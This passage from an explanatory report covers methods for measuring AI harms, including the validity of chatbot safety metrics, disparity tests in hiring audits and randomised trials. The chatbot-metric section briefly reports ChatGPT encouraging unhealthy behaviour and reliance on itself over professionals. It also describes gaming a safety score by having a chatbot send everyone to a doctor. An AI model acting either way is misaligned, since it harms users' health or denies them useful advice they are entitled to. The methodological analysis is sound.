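The exact percentages matter less than the pattern, because the search ended before most research on chatbots appeared and sorting measures by harm takes judgement. The link to harm was still missing after the search ended. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's data run to February 2026, and they too could observe only what the chatbot wrote.

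### Construct validity

Construct validity is how well a metric captures what it is meant to stand for. It depends on how people use the metric. For example, the share of unsafe answers may be valid for comparing two chatbots but not for estimating deaths.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) summarises two main threats to a metric's validity, which the psychologist Samuel Messick named in 1995. A metric can leave out part of what it should cover, as when a safety score ignores missing warnings. It can also depend on something irrelevant, as when a safety score rises whenever an answer sounds polite.

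*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI researchers often go from a vague concept to a test without defining what they are measuring. It recommends writing the definition first. Doctors and patients can then debate whether "unsafe advice" includes a failure to mention a danger sign, without having to understand the scoring software. The paper also lists seven tests of validity, which the table applies to the share of unsafe answers.

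| Test | Question |
|---|---|
| Face validity | Does the metric look reasonable? |
| Content validity | Does "unsafe" cover everything it should, and nothing else? |
| Convergent validity | Do other sound measures of unsafe advice give similar results? |
| Discriminant validity | Does the metric differ from measures of other things, such as rudeness? |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it agree with what people already know about unsafe advice? |
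| Predictive validity | Does it predict related outcomes, such as injuries? |
| Consequential validity | What happens once people start using it? |

Content validity, or how fully a metric covers the harm it stands for, is a common weak point. Wu and colleagues found that omissions caused more than 80% of the severe errors, so a rater who looks only for false statements would miss most of them. A rater who doesn't know who is asking can also miss danger. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella rescored some conversations after giving Gemini a summary of what the user had revealed in earlier ones, such as an ulcer or an eating disorder. About a quarter of those that had seemed safe were now rated high-risk.

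Convergent validity is in doubt when AI models do the rating. *No-Harm-Jury* cites a study by Nasser in which the scores from different AI judges had a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.04, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, although each model was consistent with itself. If ratings of medical advice behave the same way, a developer could still use a single judge to compare two chatbots, but the reported percentage would depend heavily on the choice of judge. Agreement wouldn't prove validity either, because several indicators may agree because of a shared bias, as *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) warns.

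Discriminant validity is hard to test for a similar reason. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examines 56 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) and cautions that general ability may drive scores on many of them. A chatbot's safety score could improve only because the model became more capable overall.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's metric does well on hypothesis validity. The high-risk share was 33–48% for questions about a person's own symptoms or illness and 8–12% for general health questions, and one would expect the first kind to be riskier.

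Nobody has tested whether the metric predicts injuries, and there is some reason to doubt that it does. Bean, Payne and colleagues ran a trial with 1,298 people in the UK and concluded that benchmarks and simulated conversations did not predict the problems real users had (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, 2026).

A developer could cut the share of a chatbot's medical answers that are unsafe to almost nothing by making it tell everyone to see a doctor. The metric would improve, but people who can't reach a doctor would lose any useful advice they had been getting.

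### When spending stood in for sickness

The best-known failure of construct validity in this field involves software that US health systems use to find patients who need extra help. The software scores patients, and those with the highest scores get more attention from nurses and additional appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital, using its scores and the medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients.

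The product was meant to identify patients with complex health needs, but it predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the next year. Spending looks like a sensible stand-in because sicker people generally get more care. The predictions also passed a standard check for bias, which tests whether people with the same score have the same result. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

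Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias when they compared patients' health instead of their spending. At the score where the hospital enrolled patients automatically, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. The health system spent $1,801 less per year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and work, as well as discrimination and distrust of doctors. Because the product predicted spending accurately, it scored Black patients as healthier than equally sick White patients.

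To estimate the size of the effect, they simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally sick at the cut-off. This raised the Black share of automatically enrolled patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new algorithms on the hospital's data, changing only the outcome that each one predicted:

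| Outcome predicted | Black share of the top 3% of scores |
|---|---|
| Total spending | 14.1% |
| Spending on emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% |

All three outcomes are defensible, and the algorithms' predictions were highly correlated, but changing the outcome nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group that would get help.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. Working with the researchers, the company then tried predicting a mix of health and spending, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. When the study appeared, they were still developing a version for use.

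These figures show that the product passed over sick people, but not how much sicker they became as a result. That depends on how well the extra help works. The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because a doctor has to diagnose a condition before it appears in the records. If Black patients see doctors less often, the real gap could be larger. Obermeyer and colleagues partly addressed this by checking blood pressure, blood sugar and other test results, which also showed that Black patients were less healthy at the same score.

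### Choices that change the result

Even with a valid metric, an assessor can get very different results from the same data. One choice is what to count and what to divide by. Combining Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's figures for the four countries gives:

| What the assessor counts | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk conversations | All conversations | 1.7% |
| High-risk conversations | Health conversations | 22% |
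| People with at least one high-risk conversation | Everyone in the study | 31–37% |
| People with at least one high-risk conversation | Everyone who asked about health | 52–62% |

All four are correct. The 1.7% is low because most of the conversations were about other things, such as work or homework, so it is a poor guide to medical safety. The 22% is the chance that a health conversation contains an unsafe answer. The 52–62%, which varies by country, is the figure to use for estimating how many people have been exposed to one.

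The time window matters most when the unit is a person. Suppose each health conversation has a 20% chance of being high-risk, independently of the others. The chance that a user has had at least one after *n* conversations is:

$$1 - (1 - 0.2)^n$$

If each conversation has an independent 20% chance of being high-risk, a person's chance of having had at least one high-risk conversation is 20% after one conversation, 67% after five and 99% after twenty. A study that follows people for longer will therefore find more of them exposed, even if the chatbot stays the same. People in the study who asked about health had about 21 such conversations on average. Far fewer than 99% of them had a high-risk one, probably because a few heavy users account for many of the conversations and because unsafe answers cluster in certain people and topics.

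A long window can also blend different products. The data start in December 2022, and the high-risk share rose with each main model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, then fell in India and Nigeria with GPT-5.2. The overall average therefore does not represent the chatbot people use now.

Comparisons raise another choice. If *p₀* is the risk without the system and *p₁* is the risk with it, then:

$$\text{absolute difference} = p_1 - p_0 \qquad \text{relative risk} = \frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

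In each of these invented cases, a chatbot doubles the risk of an injury:

| Risk without the chatbot | Risk with it | Relative risk | Extra injuries per million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2 in 1,000,000 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 | 2 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 2 in 10 | 2 | 100,000 |

"The chatbot doubles your risk" is true in every row, but it means one extra injury per million people in the top row and one per ten people in the bottom row. A single user can reasonably ignore the increase in the top row, but a regulator may not want to, because across ChatGPT's 230 million weekly health users it would mean 230 extra injuries.

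A relative figure also depends on which outcome the assessor describes. When Gemini was given users' histories, the high-risk share of the conversations it rescored in India rose from 29.3% to 44.4%, an increase of 15 percentage points. The high-risk share became 1.5 times as large, while the share that was not high-risk fell by about a fifth. Readers can work out any of these figures if the assessor reports the risk before and after a change.

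Averages can hide the people who are worst off. In Nigeria, 20.6% of health conversations were high-risk, but the rate was 27.7% for women and 10.0% for men. However, an assessor who checks enough groups will find one with a high rate by chance. Women and men had similar rates in the other three countries, so the Nigerian gap needs checking in new data before anyone bases a policy on it.

Finally, someone has to decide which scores count as high-risk. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella chose 3 or lower because their scoring guide describes a 3 as "somewhat unsafe", and they say the cut-off is their own convention. Counting only scores of 1 would have lowered the share of high-risk conversations from 20.6–26.3% to 4.4–6.0%. An assessor who picks the cut-off after seeing the scores can pick one that gives the result they want. Researchers can prevent this by publishing their analysis plan before they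 collect data, as Bean and colleagues did. A cut-off chosen in advance can still be bad, so it also helps to publish the full range of scores.

### Harms that resist counting

Some harms have no natural unit. A patient may feel that a hospital's chatbot treated her as a case number, or stop trusting her doctor after months of contradictory advice from an AI. Researchers can still measure such harms. Rismani and colleagues mention scales on which people report whether an AI system made them feel less than fully human. About 17% of the measures they collected rely on what people say they perceive, and the researchers found it hard to tell which harms these measures indicate.

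People's perceptions of harm can disagree with other evidence. In *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, Yam (2026) reports that nearly all Americans who use chatbots for health find the information helpful. But Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, who studied other countries, rated about a fifth of health conversations high-risk. People can't easily tell that advice was dangerous if nothing has gone wrong yet. Their own accounts are much better evidence of harm to dignity, however, because feeling degraded is a large part of that harm.

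Ordinal evidence ranks cases but doesn't measure the distance between them. A safety score of 2 is worse than a 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. Strictly, this rules out averages, because an average treats every step on the scale as the same size. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella report that the mean score fell by 0.58 to 0.73 points when Gemini knew the user's history. They also report that 34–41% of conversations got a lower score and only 12–14% a higher one, a comparison that doesn't assume equal steps. An assessor could measure dignity the same way, by reporting how many people felt more respected, less respected or no different after a hospital introduced a chatbot.

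Qualitative evidence can show how a harm happens. One of the researchers read 128 of the high-risk conversations and sorted them by what went wrong. In a quarter of them, ChatGPT endorsed unhealthy behaviour or encouraged people to rely on it instead of seeking professional help. That finding is more useful to a developer than an average score, although it comes from one person's reading of a small sample.

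Decision-makers tend to forget these harms when they have no numbers attached. When an assessor adds up expected harm, anything without a number counts as zero. Metcalf and colleagues also saw a drift towards harms that are easy to count. Without repeated measurement, it is also hard to know whether a harm is getting worse or whether the AI system caused it. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* raises this problem for trust in healthcare. Seeing more misinformation may lead people to distrust hospitals, or existing distrust may lead them to seek out more misinformation, and surveys taken at a single moment can't distinguish the two.

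Combining all harms into one index keeps any from being forgotten, but someone then has to decide how many humiliated patients equal one hospital stay. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* points out that no statistical test can settle such a choice. A better approach is to count the people who report each harm, repeat the count over time, and list the results next to the injury counts without adding them together. The decision-maker then has to weigh dignity against injury openly, instead of using a weight that someone else built into a formula.

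## Testing whether outcomes differ between groups

Once assessors have chosen a metric, such as the share of applicants forwarded for interview, they can compare it between groups. They use one test for the size of a gap and another for how likely it is to be due to chance, and the two tests often give conflicting results.

### The four-fifths rule and the z-test

The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Under the four-fifths rule, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024) generally regards a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring procedure puts a race, sex or ethnic group at a disadvantage.

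The z-test divides the gap by the variation to expect from chance, and a *z* of 1.96 or more counts as significant. Here are three invented employers:

| Employer | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 120 of 200 (60%) | 22 of 50 (44%) | 0.73 | 2.0 |
| Clinic | 120 of 200 (60%) | 11 of 25 (44%) | 0.73 | 1.5 |
| Retail chain | 12,000 of 20,000 (60%) | 2,850 of 5,000 (57%) | 0.95 | 3.9 |

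The shop selects 142 of its 250 applicants, or 56.8%. With groups of 200 and 50, the expected chance variation in the gap between their selection rates is 0.078. The observed gap of 0.16 is 2.0 times that.

The tests give different results for the clinic and the chain because the ratio doesn't depend on the number of applicants. If the rates stay the same and four times as many people apply from each group, *z* doubles and the ratio doesn't change.

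The clinic fails the four-fifths rule, but it would have passed, with a ratio of exactly 0.80, if it had selected one more person from group B. Even if everyone in both groups had a 60% chance of being selected, group B's ratio would fall below 0.8 about one year in eight.

The chain passes the four-fifths rule, but its gap of three percentage points is almost certainly not due to chance. The gap is small for any one applicant, yet it means 150 fewer people selected from group B, compared with eight fewer at the shop. The chain is therefore the greater concern for an assessor adding up harm across a population, while the shop is the place to start when looking for the most unequal procedure.

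Under the EEOC's guidelines, a gap that passes the four-fifths rule can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and one that fails the rule may not count if the numbers are small and the difference isn't significant. In that case, the agency may look at results over a longer period or from the same procedure elsewhere. If an employer keeps no records, the agency may infer adverse impact on a group when the employer has few workers from it.

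The ratio can also mislead when an employer selects nearly everyone or hardly anyone. With selection rates of 95% and 77%, the ratio is 0.81 and the employer passes, although people in group B are 4.6 times as likely to be rejected. With rates of 5.0% and 3.9%, the ratio is 0.78 and the employer fails over a gap of about one percentage point. Readers can see both problems if the assessor publishes the selection rates along with the ratio.

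### The calculation that New York City requires

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) sets out the calculation in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. The employer publishes these figures, the number of applicants in each category, and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. The auditor may leave out the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data.

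DCWP's worked example is a résumé tool that selected 412 of 797 White applicants and 170 of 390 Black applicants. The ratio of their selection rates is 0.84, which would pass the four-fifths rule. DCWP doesn't ask for a z-test, but these counts give a *z* of 2.6, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The only ratio below 0.8 in the example is 0.79, for the 17 Native American or Alaska Native women. It would have been 0.90 if the tool had selected one more of them. They are less than 1% of the data, so the auditor could have left their ratio out.

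Some tools give each applicant a score instead of a yes or no. For these, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants and compares the share of each group that scores above it. This can miss a gap among the top scorers, who may be the only people an employer interviews. If 1,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply and 500 from each score above the median, the ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 100 scorers, and 80 of them are from group A, the ratio for interviews is 20 divided by 80, or 0.25.

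DCWP does not set a minimum impact ratio. In its example of a tool that scores "culture fit", 3 of 12 Asian women score above the median, compared with 12 of 16 Hispanic men, so the impact ratio for Asian women is 0.33. An employer who published that ratio could keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

### Unequal results job by job at pymetrics

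The résumé example also pools applicants from several employers, which can hide a disparity. If one employer selects 60 of 100 people from group A and 40 of 100 from group B, and another selects the reverse numbers, the ratio of selection rates is 0.67 at each employer but 1.00 when pooled.

Pooling applicants across employers can also create a disparity. Suppose one employer accepts 60% of applicants from either group and another accepts 20%. If 800 of 1,000 people in group A apply to the first employer and 200 to the second, while 200 of 1,000 people in group B apply to the first and 800 to the second, the pooled acceptance rates are 52% for group A and 28% for group B. The ratio is 0.54, although neither employer treats the groups differently.

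The pymetrics data contain a real disparity that pooling the data hides. Bommasani and colleagues had records from 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. Applicants played online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in the pymetrics database. The model scored each applicant from 0 to 1, and pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5.

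The company tried to remove bias from every model, and its researchers had found no worrying disparity when they pooled all applications. The pooled ratio for Black applicants was 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately and counted adverse impact only where the ratio failed the rule and the gap was significant.

| Group | Positions tested | With adverse impact | After correction for multiple tests |
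|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Asian | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Hispanic | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

The correction is there because anyone who runs hundreds of tests will get some false alarms, even if every position is fair. Bommasani and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which starts from the p-value of each test. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if no true difference exists. The researcher ranks the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank *k* for which:

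$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m} \times 0.05$$

The researcher then keeps only the results from rank 1 to rank *k*. On average, no more than 5% of these should be false alarms, or about four of the 82 positions for Black applicants. The correction removes most of the findings for Hispanic applicants, so the evidence of adverse impact on them is weak.

The corrected figure for Black applicants, 10.6%, is the better estimate of how common the problem is. But an investigator looking at one employer's job runs only one test, and Bommasani and colleagues note that the uncorrected results may matter just as much for enforcement.

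About 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one of the 82 positions. If the models for those positions had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the most selected group, 11,513 more of their applications would have received a recommendation. Nobody knows how many of those recommendations would have led to a job.

Race data are missing for about 60% of applicants, partly because each employer decides whether pymetrics may ask. Bommasani and colleagues tested only positions where at least 30 people had reported their race, which left 974 of the 1,746 positions untested for Black applicants. They expect the true amount of adverse impact to be higher than their count, and they are almost certainly right about the number of people affected. The percentage of positions with adverse impact could be higher or lower than they found, because employers who allow the question may differ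 from those who don't.

### Repeated rejection

Comparisons between groups can't show whether the same individuals, of any race, are repeatedly rejected. Bommasani and colleagues therefore also counted people who got a "do not recommend" for every position they applied to. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were rejected for all four. The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average, so if the four decisions were independent, only about 3% of people would be rejected every time (0.418 to the fourth power). The researchers' own baseline, which uses each position's actual rejection rate, was also significantly lower than the observed rate.

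Pymetrics reused 42 models at more than one company. Applicants could play its games only once every 330 days, so a bad session counted against them for most of a year.

Bommasani and colleagues looked for the same pattern in an experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. In that data, repeated rejection was about as common as independent decisions would predict. The comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues made their applicants about equally appealing, while real applicants differ in ability. A weak applicant will get repeated rejections even when recruiters decide independently. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of ability, so they can't tell how much of the pattern comes from the shared vendor.

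Few people in the data could have suffered this harm, because 84% of applicants applied only once. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, and about 21 of them (4%) received no recommendation. The harm could be much more common among people who apply widely in an industry where most employers use one vendor. In a simulation, applicants had to apply to 25 positions to have a 99.9% chance of at least one recommendation, compared with ten if the decisions were independent.

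### Equal totals and unequal stages in Barcelona

An assessor who looks only at the start and end of a hiring process can also miss disparities. Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency, finds candidates on the commercial platform TalentClue and sends shortlists to employers. *Applied and Filtered* examined about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings between September 2017 and September 2022. Women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. These shares imply that women were about 0.93 times as likely as men to be hired.

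The results for shortlisting were less even:

| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary of €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Women did as well as men for part-time and low-paid jobs but worse for the others. A total that counts every hire equally can't show this. The gaps for better-paid and full-time jobs are highly statistically significant, but the tests probably overstate the certainty because they treat each pairing as independent, even though one candidate can appear in many.

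The equal total is itself uncertain. Barcelona Activa doesn't systematically track what happens after it sends a shortlist, so its records of who got hired are incomplete. Gender is also missing from 24% of the records.

People aged 55 and over are 15.6% of the local labour force, but none appear in the data. An impact ratio can't show their absence, because a group with no applicants has no selection rate. The agency may have failed to reach them, or someone may have removed them from the dataset.

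The audit couldn't establish where the disparities came from. TalentClue's vendor didn't tell the agency or the auditors how the platform matches and ranks candidates, or give them the results of any fairness tests. The platform lets the agency's staff filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody recorded whether they did, or which keywords they used. The auditors also had no data on candidates' skills or experience. The platform, the staff and differences between candidates could each explain part of the gap.

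An audit's result also depends on when it is done. The gap in shortlisting rates between men and women shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Shortlisting rates also halved over that period, from about 18% to 9%, and a gap in percentage points tends to shrink when both rates fall. But these figures imply that the impact ratio improved too, from roughly 0.7 to 0.9.

If the whole selection process for a job shows no adverse impact, the EEOC usually won't examine the separate stages, so US employers have some reason to look only at totals. This "bottom line" approach makes sense when the outcome that matters is who gets the job. It applies to one job at a time, so it wouldn't justify adding up thousands of different vacancies, as the Barcelona total does.

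### Why error rates can't all be equal

Selection rates don't show whether the decisions were correct. Sometimes an assessor can find out later, as with COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The assessor can then compare the tool's mistakes between groups, using these quantities:

- The base rate, *b*, is the share of the group that reoffends.
- The predictive value, *v*, is the share of people flagged as high-risk who do reoffend.
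- The miss rate, *m*, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool fails to flag.
- The false positive rate is the share of people who don't reoffend but whom the tool flags anyway.

A fair tool might seem to need the same predictive value, miss rate and false positive rate for every group. If the base rates differ, no realistic tool can achieve this. Consider 1,000 people from each of two groups, and a tool with a predictive value of 0.6 and a miss rate of 0.3 for both:

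| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders flagged (70%) | 350 | 210 |
| Everyone flagged (reoffenders flagged ÷ 0.6) | 583 | 350 |
| People flagged by mistake | 233 | 140 |
| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 47% | 20% |

Someone who would never reoffend is more than twice as likely to get a false flag in the group with the higher base rate. The same steps in symbols give:

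$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{b}{1-b} \times \frac{1-v}{v} \times (1-m)$$

If *v* and *m* are the same for both groups, only the base rate *b* can vary, so different base rates must produce different false positive rates, unless the tool never flags anyone by mistake or catches no reoffenders.

Base rates often differ between groups in real data. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) reports that 52.3% of African-American defendants and 39.1% of white defendants in the COMPAS data reoffended within two years. With the invented predictive value and miss rate above, those base rates would give false positive rates of 51% and 30%.

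A developer could bring the false positive rate down to 20% for both groups and keep the miss rate at 30%. In the group where 50% reoffend, the tool would flag 350 reoffenders and 100 other people, for a predictive value of 78%, compared with 60% in the other group. A judge would have to interpret a flag differently depending on the defendant's group.

The original tool would also fail the four-fifths rule, because it leaves 41.7% of one group unflagged and 65% of the other, a ratio of 0.64. Its developer could report equal predictive value, a critic could report unequal false positive rates and adverse impact, and both reports would be true.

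Which metric to use depends on which harm the assessor wants to measure. The false positive rate comes closest to measuring the harm to people the tool wrongly flags. The predictive value is more useful for deciding how far to trust a flag. The base rates may also be wrong, because records of reoffending include only people who were caught. If police watch one group more closely, its recorded base rate will be too high compared with other groups, and some of its apparent reoffenders will differ from other people only in having been arrested.

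In hiring, assessors can rarely make these comparisons at all, because nobody learns how well the rejected applicants would have done the job.

### Changing only the name

Two groups of applicants differ in many ways, any of which could explain a gap in selection rates. In a paired test, the assessor removes these differences by submitting the same application twice and changing only a detail that signals the group, usually the name.

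Suppose an assessor runs each of 1,000 résumés through a screening tool twice, once with a name typical of group A and once with a name typical of group B.

| Result | Résumés |
|---|---|
| Selected under both names | 450 |
| Rejected under both names | 480 |
| Selected only with the group A name | 45 |
| Selected only with the group B name | 25 |

Only the 70 résumés with mixed results say anything about the effect of the name. If the name made no difference, they should split about evenly. McNemar's test checks this by comparing the number that succeeded only with the group A name, *a*, with the number that succeeded only with the group B name, *b*:

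$$z = \frac{a - b}{\sqrt{a + b}} = \frac{45 - 25}{\sqrt{70}} = 2.4$$

The result is significant even though the selection rates, 49.5% and 47.5%, differ by only two percentage points. If the assessor had compared two unrelated sets of 1,000 résumés with those rates, *z* would have been 0.9. A paired test can therefore detect a much smaller effect with the same number of decisions.

Language models can give different answers to an identical prompt, so some of the 70 mixed results might have appeared even if the name had stayed the same. The assessor can measure this noise by running each unchanged résumé repeatedly, but comparing gaps taken from different numbers of scores can mislead. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) describe making this mistake. They gave a model the same profile under six names and found that the gap between the highest and lowest scores was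 about 2.4 times the gap between two runs under one name. They first read this as substantial bias. But the highest and lowest of six random scores tend to be further apart than two random scores. With normally distributed noise, the average gap would be 2.25 times as large even if the names had no effect.

After correcting the error, Morla and colleagues analysed 7,909 decisions by four models on hiring, lending and medical triage. The names signalled whether the person was White, Black or Hispanic, and male or female. The researchers found a consistent effect in four combinations of model and prompt, all in hiring. In all four, applicants with names typical of White men scored lowest, the opposite of what most such tests find. The effect was less than a third of the standard deviation between runs. Three of the four models came from one company, and Morla and colleagues don't present the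 result as a general finding about AI.

A name also signals more than race and sex. Morla and colleagues checked how people or models might interpret the names they used and found that perceived social class varied with perceived race, so a paired test measures the effect of everything the name suggests.

An assessor with access to the scoring software can change more than the applicant's name. Barach's method replaces an applicant's protected attributes, and details closely linked to them, with those of the advantaged group, then rescores the applicant. On US census data, where a high income stood in for being hired, a reviewer who checked the 5% of decisions with the most suspicious results would find 55% of the harmed people. But Barach counts people as harmed if the same substitution would reverse their rejection, so the result shows that the method ranks cases efficiently, not that it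 finds everyone who suffered discrimination. The method also misses any linked detail that the assessor didn't think to replace.

Paired tests miss disparities that come from something other than the changed detail. The pymetrics models did not take names as input, so changing names would not have affected their recommendations, even for the 82 positions with adverse impact on Black applicants.

### What a disparity proves

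A significant disparity shows that a process selects one group less often than another, and that chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The cause could be the software, the recruiters, the job requirements or the mix of people who applied. The EEOC gives the example of a special recruiting programme, which can bring in minority applicants who aren't typical of the usual pool. An employer that tries harder to recruit from group B could therefore get a worse ratio as a result.

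Unlike a comparison of outcomes between groups, a paired test can show that the changed detail affected the decision. If a tool rejects more résumés when only the name changes, the name caused the difference. Neither test shows intent, and neither shows that people would be better off without the tool, since recruiters working alone might be more biased.

Equal outcomes between groups don't prove fairness either. If 60% of group B and 40% of group A are qualified, and an employer selects 40% of each group, the impact ratio is 1.00, which shows no disparity, but at least a third of group B's qualified applicants are rejected.

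This is why US law has usually treated a disparity as the start of a case. *Facets of Disparate Impact* (Briscoe and Gebremedhin, 2024) traces the approach to *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 Supreme Court decision that employers must show a hiring test relates to job performance. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Court ruled for firefighters who had done well on a promotion test after the city of New Haven threw out the results because of the gap between racial groups.

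An impact ratio doesn't measure whether a test is relevant to the job. One commenter on New York City's draft audit rule objected that an audit based only on impact ratios equates bias with differences between groups. Briscoe and Gebremedhin propose an index that subtracts the share of each group that is qualified from the share selected. In their example, an employer promotes 1 of 6 people from one group and 8 of 18 from another, for an impact ratio of 0.38. But only one person in the smaller group and seven in the larger one were qualified, and the employer promoted all of them. The index is −0.06, close to the 0 that would mean no bias.

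To use the index, an assessor has to know who was qualified, which is what the employer was using the test to find out. If the assessor relies on supervisors' ratings and the supervisors are biased, the index will not show their bias. The hospital software had the same weakness, because spending was a biased measure of who was sick.

The legal status of these tests is now in dispute. Under the established approach, workers first show that a specific policy causes a significant disparity. The employer can answer that the policy serves a legitimate business purpose, but the workers can still win by showing a less discriminatory alternative. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Justice Department found the EEOC's guidelines unconstitutional because they allow liability without regard to likely intent. The department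 would presume that selection procedures are related to the job and would require workers to prove that the challenged practice itself caused the disparity. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has asked the White House to review a proposal to withdraw the guidelines.

Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, defends the older approach in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. She argues that the law sets the right test for any screening tool, which is whether it measures what the job requires. She also warns that AI tools can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer can't explain. Under the Justice Department's approach, workers would have to prove what caused a disparity, and the Barcelona auditors couldn't do that even with five years of the agency's own records.

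## Experiments that compare people with and without the system

Experiments are better for finding causes than records like Barcelona's, because the researchers decide who gets the system. If they assign it at random, the people with and without it should be alike in other respects, so the system is the likely cause of any clear difference in how they fare afterwards.

### Why random assignment works

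Suppose a chatbot has no effect on anyone's mental health. In a group of 2,000 people, 1,000 are lonely. This year, 20% of the lonely people and 5% of the others will become depressed, whether or not they use the chatbot. Lonely people are more interested in it, so 800 of them sign up, along with 200 of the others.

| Who decides | Depressed, with the chatbot | Depressed, without it |
|---|---|---|
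| People choose for themselves | 170 of 1,000 (17%) | 80 of 1,000 (8%) |
| A coin toss | 125 of 1,000 (12.5%) | 125 of 1,000 (12.5%) |

When people choose for themselves whether to use the chatbot, it appears to double the risk. If a coin toss assigns them instead, each group gets about 500 lonely people and the difference in risk disappears.

In symbols, *Y₁* is how a person would fare with the system, *Y₀* is how the same person would fare without it, and *E* means the average. The gap between users and non-users has two parts:

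$$E[Y_1 \mid \text{users}] - E[Y_0 \mid \text{non-users}] = \underbrace{E[Y_1 - Y_0 \mid \text{users}]}_{\text{effect on users}} + \underbrace{E[Y_0 \mid \text{users}] - E[Y_0 \mid \text{non-users}]}_{\text{gap that existed anyway}}$$

In the example, the effect on users is zero, and the gap that existed anyway is nine percentage points. Random assignment makes that gap zero on average, even for differences that nobody measured, leaving the average causal effect. One group can still get more lonely people by chance, and the confidence interval allows for this.

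Researchers can usually assign access to a system but can't force people to use it. If half the people given access to a chatbot ignore it, a ten-point effect on those who use it appears as a five-point average effect across the group. Researchers still normally compare the whole groups, because comparing only the users with everyone else would again mean comparing people who chose for themselves whether to use the system.

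### Designing a trial

Uplift studies are experiments that measure how much AI changes what people can do. The largest one in a physical laboratory took place in the summer of 2025 at Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts. In that study, 153 novices worked alone for eight weeks on five laboratory tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Of the novices, 77 could use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 could use only the internet.

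The control group used the internet without AI, so the trial measures how much AI helps beyond search engines and videos. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the control group's devices and network, because AI use in that group would shrink the measured difference. Four of the group's 76 members later admitted to occasional use, but leaving them out didn't change the conclusions. All 153 participants had four hours of training in using AI before they were randomly assigned to groups. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, most of the practitioners its developers interviewed thought participants need such training, or prior experience, if a study is meant to show the most a model can do.

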